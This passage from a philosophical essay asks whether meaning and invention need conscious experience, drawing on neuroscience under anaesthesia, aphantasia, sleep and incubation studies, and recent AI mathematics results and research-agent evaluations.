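The failed replications fit the idea that people need consciousness to combine words into a new thought. That would matter for the meaning claim, but it is too early to conclude it. The flashing patterns may disrupt vision so early that the brain never identifies the words, in which case the experiments would not test what it can do with words it has identified. Even if reading a new sentence requires consciousness, it may require only access, not felt experience. A global workspace theorist would expect the brain to need several words in a shared workspace before it can combine them, whether or not anything in the workspace is felt.

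### Listening under anaesthesia

Sounds still reach the brain under general anaesthesia. Vigi Katlowitz and colleagues examined how the brain responds to them in *Plasticity and language in the anaesthetized human hippocampus* (*Nature*, 2026). The team studied seven people having brain surgery for severe epilepsy, according to Isaacs-Thomas (2026) in *Hippocampus May Remain Active Under Anesthesia*. They recorded from the hippocampus, a region vital for learning and memory, with probes fine enough to pick up individual neurons.

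The team played the patients a podcast. Scientific American reports that some neurons fired for nouns and others for verbs. The firing rates also reflected categories of meaning, with "cat" close to "dog" but far from "pen". Sameer Sheth, the neurosurgeon who spoke for the team, was most impressed that the neurons seemed to predict the next word. In Baylor College of Medicine's *Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human brain*, he says that the brains of fully anaesthetised patients continue to analyse the world around them.

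The finding about categories is the most relevant to meaning. Nouns and verbs differ in their position in a sentence and often in how they sound, so a neuron might tell them apart without responding to what they mean. "Cat" and "dog" sound nothing alike, which makes it much more likely that the neurons were responding to meaning. The claim about prediction is harder to assess, because neighbouring words in ordinary speech tend to be related. A neuron that responds to "milk" will carry some information about a "cow" in the next few words even if it predicts nothing. To show prediction, researchers need to find that neurons carry more information about the next word than the current word already provides.

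Detecting information in neurons also doesn't show that the brain uses it. The same problem applies to probes that read the position of an Othello board from a model's internal activity. Neurons might sort words into animals and tools without anything in the patient's brain working out what the speaker was claiming. According to Technology Networks, the results come from only one region of the brain and may not apply to other anaesthetics, sleep or coma. Nature published an *Author Correction* (2026) to the paper on 1 September.

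Some of the patients may have had experiences while anaesthetised. Doctors judge that a patient is unconscious mainly because she doesn't respond and later remembers nothing, but the drugs that keep patients still can also stop a conscious patient from responding. Robert Sanders and colleagues (2017) used a cuff to keep the paralysing drug out of one forearm, and 12 of 260 patients squeezed a hand when asked after receiving a general anaesthetic. That is fewer than 5 per cent, so such cases probably don't explain findings from seven people. But some people also dream under anaesthesia, and dreamers have experiences even if they can't respond.

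If the patients really had no experiences, the recordings are better evidence against the strong version than the experiments with masked words are. The activity continued throughout a podcast instead of briefly following a single word, so it is harder to explain as a fleeting experience that nobody could report. A supporter of the strong version would have to say that a neuron's response to "cat" is not about cats, even though it resembles the response to "dog" and, apparently, activity in the hippocampus of someone who is awake.

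### Whether the meaning is borrowed

Someone who holds the moderate version can accept all of this. She can say that the neurons' activity has content, but only because the patients learned about cats and dogs while awake, just as a sleeper's belief about monkeys gets its meaning from conscious life. The same reply works for masked words, since everyone in those experiments had consciously learned to read.

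The reply is reasonable, but it makes the moderate version hard to test. Suppose researchers played the podcast to patients in a language they had never learned, and the neurons no longer distinguished animals from tools. This would show that the response depends on learning, but not that the learning had to be conscious, because the patients who did know the podcast's language would all have learned it consciously.

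A better test would need someone to learn what a word means without ever being conscious of it. Katlowitz and colleagues report a much simpler kind of learning under anaesthesia. Before testing speech, they played a series of identical tones with an occasional odd one, and over about ten minutes the neurons became better at distinguishing the odd tones from the rest. Tones don't mean anything, so this result doesn't challenge the moderate version. But suppose patients under anaesthesia repeatedly heard an invented word together with the sound of a barking dog, and their neurons came to treat the word like "dog". Nobody would ever have consciously understood the new word. A supporter of the moderate version could still trace its content to the patients' earlier experiences of dogs. That explanation would fail only if someone had learned about dogs unconsciously as well.

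No human has a history like that, but a language model might. If a model has no experiences, it has learned everything it knows about dogs without any. The moderate theorist can say that its words get their meaning from the people who wrote its training text, or that they have no meaning at all. A causal or teleological theorist will say that training gave the model's states their content directly. Both theorists can predict the same answers to every question about dogs, so the model's answers can't be used to tell which theorist is right.

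## Whether imagination and invention need experience

A model's answers about dogs can't show whether its words mean anything, but an invention might be better evidence. If imagination needs experience, a system without it should never create new concepts and rules, however well it answers questions. Human invention can provide evidence too, because some people invent things without mental images, and many say their best ideas came while they were busy with something else.

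### People who cannot picture things

Most people asked to think of an apple see one in the mind's eye, but a person with aphantasia only knows what apples look like. According to *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia*, Francis Galton began the systematic study of such differences in 1880, and Adam Zeman and colleagues introduced the term in 2015. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* gives the prevalence of aphantasia as about 4 per cent, while *Unconscious mental imagery* cites estimates of 5 to 8 per cent. Aphantasia requires only a lack of voluntary imagery, and some people with it still see images in their dreams.

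Researchers usually measure visual imagery with the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire, which asks people to picture sixteen things, such as a friend's face or a rising sun, and to rate each image from 1 (no image at all) to 5 (as vivid as seeing). Many researchers count a total of 32 or less as aphantasia, which includes people who answer 2 throughout because every image is vague and dim. *Diversity of aphantasia revealed by multiple assessments of visual imagery* reports that scores on the questionnaire don't always match people's own view of whether they have aphantasia. This may be because some people take "imagine" to mean "think of" and others take it to mean "see".

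Two other tests don't rely on people's descriptions of their images. In *binocular rivalry*, one eye is shown a red pattern and the other a green one, and people are usually aware of only one colour at a time. Someone who has just pictured the red pattern for a few seconds is more likely to see the red one. Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson (2018) tested fifteen people with aphantasia and found that, on average, what they had tried to picture made no difference to what they saw. The other test measures pupils, which shrink in bright light. Most people's pupils also shrink slightly when the person imagines something bright. Lachlan Kay and colleagues (2022) found no such response to imagined brightness in people with aphantasia, although their pupils reacted normally to real shapes. Their pupils did widen when they tried to imagine four shapes instead of one, which suggests they were making an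 effort.

These results make it unlikely that people with aphantasia are just describing ordinary images differently. In *Imagine, and you will find*, Monzel, Keidel and Reuter (2021) found that imagery didn't guide the attention of people with aphantasia during a visual search. Frightening stories also affect them less than they affect other people, though frightening pictures do not.

People with aphantasia, who have little or no mental imagery, can still be inventive. Ed Catmull, who co-founded the film studio Pixar and developed basic methods for drawing curved surfaces by computer, says that he can't picture anything. When he surveyed his colleagues, production managers tended to report stronger imagery than artists. Zeman and colleagues (2020) compared 2,000 people with aphantasia and 200 with unusually vivid imagery. Those with aphantasia were more likely to work in science, computing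 or mathematics, and those with vivid imagery in the arts. But the participants had contacted the researchers themselves, and people choose jobs based on what they like as well as what they can do.

Tests of ability also suggest that imagery matters only a little. Nick LeBoutillier and David Marks (2003) combined nine studies of *divergent thinking* (for example, listing unusual uses for a brick). Differences in reported imagery accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in scores. Kay and colleagues (2024) found that people with aphantasia were slower than others at judging whether two rotated shapes matched, but more accurate. However, people with aphantasia tend to give fewer details when describing possible events in their own future. So imagery seems to help people fill in a scene, but the evidence doesn't show that they need it to invent a method.

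Researchers disagree about whether people with aphantasia lack images or only lack awareness of them. *Unconscious mental imagery* takes the condition as evidence of images that people don't experience. On this view, someone who can rotate a shape in thought may be using an image without being aware of it. Brogaard and Gatzia (2017) also discuss unconscious imagination in *Unconscious Imagination and the Mental Imagery Debate*. In 2025 Shuai Chang and colleagues found that they could tell from activity in the early visual cortex what people with aphantasia were trying to picture. In other people this activity resembled the activity produced by seeing the same thing, but in people with aphantasia it did not. Their brains were representing something, but it is questionable whether it should be called an image.

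Whichever side is right, felt visual imagery isn't necessary for invention. People with aphantasia invent things either with the help of unfelt images or without images of any kind. A defender of the imagination claim can still appeal to other experiences, such as inner speech or the felt thinking that Lennon attributes to some people with aphantasia.

### Ideas that arrive during a break

In a 1908 lecture, the mathematician Henri Poincaré described discovering a new class of functions. He spent two weeks trying to prove that no such functions could exist. One night, after drinking black coffee, he couldn't sleep, and ideas seemed to collide until pairs locked together. By morning he had shown that some of the functions did exist. Later he left Caen on a geological excursion and stopped thinking about mathematics. As he was stepping onto an omnibus, he suddenly realised that the transformations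 he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry.

Poincaré thought that his mind had kept working unconsciously. He believed the unconscious mind forms great numbers of combinations of ideas, most of them useless, and that only the few that appeal to the mathematician's sense of beauty reach consciousness. He observed that when one of his sudden ideas turned out to be false, it would usually have been elegant if true. We should expect this if ideas reach consciousness because they are elegant, whether or not they are true.

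Both sides can cite Poincaré's account. Someone who rejects the imagination claim can point out that he did not experience forming or comparing the combinations. A defender can reply that a felt sense of beauty selected the good ones. But in his account, the selection determines which ideas become conscious, so it happens before he is aware of them. He may have felt the beauty only afterwards, in which case something in his brain responded to elegance without his feeling it.

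Taking a break from a problem can help people solve it, an effect psychologists call *incubation*. In a typical experiment, one group works on a problem for twenty minutes without stopping, while another works for ten minutes, does something else, then returns to the problem for ten more. Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod (2009) combined 117 such studies and found that breaks improved performance by an average of about 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who took a break did better than about 61 per cent of those who didn't. Breaks helped more when people had to produce many ideas than when they had to find the one solution to a puzzle.

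A real but modest benefit of this kind could arise without unconscious work on the problem. People may return less tired, or they may have forgotten a wrong approach that was blocking them. They may also have kept thinking about the problem when they were supposed to be doing something else. Ken Gilhooly and colleagues (2013) found that people working on a verbal problem gained more from a break spent on a spatial task than on another verbal one, while people working on a spatial problem gained more from a verbal task. This is some evidence for unconscious work, because a similar task would compete for the same mental resources. But a different kind of task might also be better at clearing away old ideas.

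The stronger claim that unconscious thought is better than conscious thought has less support. Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2006) reported that people distracted by anagrams before deciding chose better among cars with many features. Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) repeated the basic comparison with 399 people and found no advantage for distraction. Their review of earlier studies suggested that the effect came mostly from studies with small samples.

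Even when incubation works, the person is awake and having experiences throughout the break. People daydream during breaks, and a daydream is an experience even if they aren't attending to the problem. These experiments therefore show at most that people can make progress on a problem without attending to it, not that they can do so without experience.

Deep sleep is a better test. Kristin Sanders and colleagues (2019) gave 57 people puzzles in the evening and played a different sound with each. While the people were in deep sleep that night, equipment in their homes played the sounds for some of the puzzles they hadn't solved. The next morning they solved about 32 per cent of those puzzles and 21 per cent of the other unsolved ones. Other researchers have studied whether naps help people discover a hidden rule, which is closer to the imagination claim. Célia Lacaux and colleagues (2021)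 gave people number problems with a secret shortcut. Of those who reached only the lightest stage of sleep, 83 per cent later found the shortcut, compared with 30 per cent of those who stayed awake and 14 per cent of those who slept more deeply. Anika Löwe and colleagues (2025), using a different task, found the greatest benefit from a somewhat deeper stage.

The lightest stage of sleep is often full of dreamlike images, so Lacaux's result is no evidence of discovery without experience. People in deep sleep have fewer experiences but sometimes report them when researchers wake them. Sleep may have rearranged what the sleepers in all three studies remembered, but they solved the problems after waking up, when they were conscious.

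### Machines that work out the rules of a game

A machine may have no experiences. If so, anything it really invents would count against the claim that imagination needs experience. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published papers that the person who maintains the list of problems didn't know about. Results from 2026 are harder to explain this way. To decide what they show, we also need to know which of Boden's three kinds of creativity the machine used: recombining familiar ideas, exploring what existing rules allow, or changing the rules.

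ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls, the rules and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games, but when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5 per cent. In September the foundation gave two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported the higher one.

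The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes on its moves. The foundation got the lower score with the standard harness it uses for every company's models, and it treats this score as the one for fair comparisons. It got the higher score with a harness that had features OpenAI designed to manage the model's *context*, the record of earlier moves and results that the model works from. A person playing the games remembers what she has tried without special help, so it isn't obvious that the extra features make the test too easy. But the model and those features produced the higher score together.

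On either score, Astra found many rules that nobody had told it by trying things out, but someone had already written those rules. This exploration shows that a system can form and test a hypothesis about an unfamiliar rule, which an inventor also needs to do, but it doesn't show that a system can produce a rule that didn't exist before.

### Machines that solve open problems

Open problems in mathematics are better evidence, because nobody could have planted the solutions. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them for their importance and difficulty. A system must write its solution in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Five models each had one attempt per problem, with a budget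 of $300. Astra solved two problems and the others solved none.

Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets, which brought Astra's total to five. Problem 1, for example, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set of *n* numbers is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture in two of four attempts.

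A proof changes the rules in the way that matters if it introduces concepts or methods that let people think in ways they couldn't before. Every proof that Lean accepts follows from fixed axioms by fixed rules, but calling them all exploration for that reason is too broad to be useful, because mathematicians could write Poincaré's proofs in Lean too. Mathematicians hadn't yet studied the five solutions closely when Epoch AI announced them, so for now it is safest to call these solutions exploration.

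OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was much larger, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written mostly by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The model tried about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI claimed some success on roughly 9 per cent of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solutions of special cases for another 27 per cent. Within days, the company withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen others.

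Outsiders have confirmed only part of this work. According to Leech and colleagues, 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, although Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the figure at about a third. Lean can guarantee that a proof is sound, but people still have to check that it proves the right thing. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, Anders Hansen and his team found that the Lean proof didn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the October results to be correct or repairable, but says some of the unchecked ones may contain serious errors.

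The most famous October result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the function's important zeros lie on the centre line of a certain strip. Previously, nobody could rule out zeros from more than a narrowing sliver at the edges. The model's claimed proof excludes them from an eighth of the strip on each side, and others have independently rechecked the Lean proof. The mathematician Frank Calegari called it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH", the full hypothesis. Yet the manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. It also proves a new *sieve*, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after removing those with certain factors. So the result looks mainly like recombination, which can evidently produce very surprising results.

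Another manuscript claims that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers by adding and multiplying, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had hoped to prove this by defining the whole numbers within the fractions in a particular way, but nobody could find the definition. The model's proof doesn't need it. The method may be new, but the proof depends on two other results from the same release that nobody had confirmed. The manuscript also shows that a program can produce an argument about what no program can do, though a single theorem doesn't refute Penrose.

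In November a committee of five physicists accepted another OpenAI proof, which puts part of the mathematics of particle physics on a firm footing. They had checked that the Lean code matched the problem, but said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page version in ordinary language. The proof is an example of exploration, although an extremely difficult one. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that it builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s.

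The best candidate for a change of rules also dates from November, when OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture. The conjecture is that some quantities are easy to define but have no efficient formula. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that many of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are arrays of numbers, and infers that AI is now creating general mathematical tools. Three independent programs had checked Anthropic's proof, but there was no record of a full review by mathematicians. If the framework is as new as this suggests and other people start to use it, it will be hard to deny that a machine has transformed part of mathematics.

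### Research that the experts rejected

Mathematics suits machines because a proof is either correct or not, whereas in other research somebody has to decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and access to powerful computers. The original authors then reviewed the resulting papers as they would submissions to a leading conference, and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

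The agents did all the engineering, and their first ideas resembled the original authors'. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial data sets and gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent planned to spend at least 36 hours comparing three methods but settled on one after five hours. When an automatic reviewer judged their papers not good enough, the agents added qualifications instead of starting again. The human reviewers found new data sets and some new methods in the papers, built mostly on earlier work, so the papers count as recombination. A different model made almost all the same mistakes.

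A defender of the imagination claim would expect this kind of failure, since the agents could carry out a plan but couldn't rethink it. However, Kirgis and colleagues disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or had become fixed on an early conclusion. One of the papers scored 3 out of 4 for originality. The evidence is also limited, because there were only two papers and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Human researchers, who do have experiences, often cling to a poor approach too, so the agents' failure need not come from a lack of experience.

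### What people supplied

Defenders can accept that the mathematical results are new but argue that people did the part that required imagination by posing the problems, developing the concepts in the model's training text and deciding which results were worth having.

The reply about goals is partly right, because OpenAI chose to test the model on thousands of problems, many of them famous. But according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), several mathematicians suspect that the model itself posed some of the questions, because they are so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI didn't respond when a magazine asked about this. The company also says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's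 advice to treat such claims as unverified until other people can use the model. We therefore don't know exactly how much people contributed.

A result from 24 November is better evidence that people supplied the judgement of worth. An OpenAI manuscript claims to establish how fast the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers must grow as the tables get larger. Doubling the width of the tables makes the work eight times as long with the school method and, according to the manuscript, about 4.8 times as long with the best possible method. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that the computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed another result within the proof. According to one step, the number of components in a circuit that checks a list for duplicates must grow faster than the length of the list. Earlier results of this type had never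 shown more than proportional growth. Williams calls the problem "almost a black hole for research from the early 1970s". OpenAI hadn't announced the result, which specialists had yet to confirm, and Zamir isn't sure that anyone there had noticed its importance.

If the step is correct, the model produced something valuable and two people recognised its value. But they could explain its value by comparing the result with what was already known, and a program with a good list of earlier results and open questions could make the same comparison. Recognising the result may have felt like something to them, but that doesn't show that the feeling was necessary. Poincaré's case is similar, since something in him seems to have picked out the elegant combination before he felt its elegance.

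The reply also applies to human inventors. A doctoral student usually gets her problem from a supervisor, her concepts from books and the verdict on her work from examiners. If she finds a new method, we still say she invented it. So the fact that people set a machine's problems and judge its answers doesn't show that they did the inventing. People did play a larger part in forming the machine's concepts, because it learned from millions of them.

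Russell Impagliazzo helped to propose a well-known hypothesis that OpenAI and Anthropic say their models have disproved. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, he explains his regret by saying that people who solve a problem share the thinking behind the solution, which is often worth more than the solution itself. That is a good reason to prefer a human discoverer, but a discoverer who explains a result badly has still discovered it.

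This reply leaves the imagination claim testable. Researchers could let a system choose its own questions and invent its own concepts, without people picking out the promising ones, and see whether mathematicians later adopt any of them. Someone who thinks people have been supplying the imagination should expect mathematicians to adopt very few.

### Whether the claim can still be wrong

Another reply is that the machines produced symbols we find new and useful but didn't imagine anything, because they had no experience of a possibility that wasn't yet real.

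If "imagining" means having a certain kind of experience, then a system without experience cannot imagine by definition, and no result could show otherwise. But the imagination claim is about creating new concepts and rules, and a rule that nobody imagined is still a new rule. Suppose someone claims that only human hands can knit a certain pattern. Shown a machine-made jumper with exactly that pattern, she may answer that it doesn't count as knitting because no hands were involved. This keeps her claim true only by changing its meaning, and it is no longer a claim about which patterns machines can make.

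Defenders could avoid this by saying in advance what a system without experience will never produce. For example, they could rule out a concept as fruitful as the mathematical concept of a group, or a new branch of mathematics that people take up for reasons its makers never gave them. If a machine then produced one, they would have to give up the claim or accept that the machine has experiences.

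The second option is consistent, but if inventing something proves that a machine has experiences, no invention could count against the claim. We would need another way to find out whether the machine feels anything, and functionalists and integrated information theorists could disagree about that even if they agreed about every theorem the machine had proved.

Sleepers may be easier to study than machines because we can wake them and ask what they experienced. Researchers could play sounds associated with unsolved puzzles during deep sleep, wake people shortly afterwards, and compare those who report a dream with those who report no experience. If the sounds helped only the dreamers solve the puzzles the next day, that would be evidence that experience contributes something. If they helped both groups equally, the progress made during sleep probably didn't depend on experience. People forget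 dreams, though, so some who report no experience may have had one. Everyone would also be awake when they wrote down the answer, so the study couldn't rule out that experience is needed at that stage.
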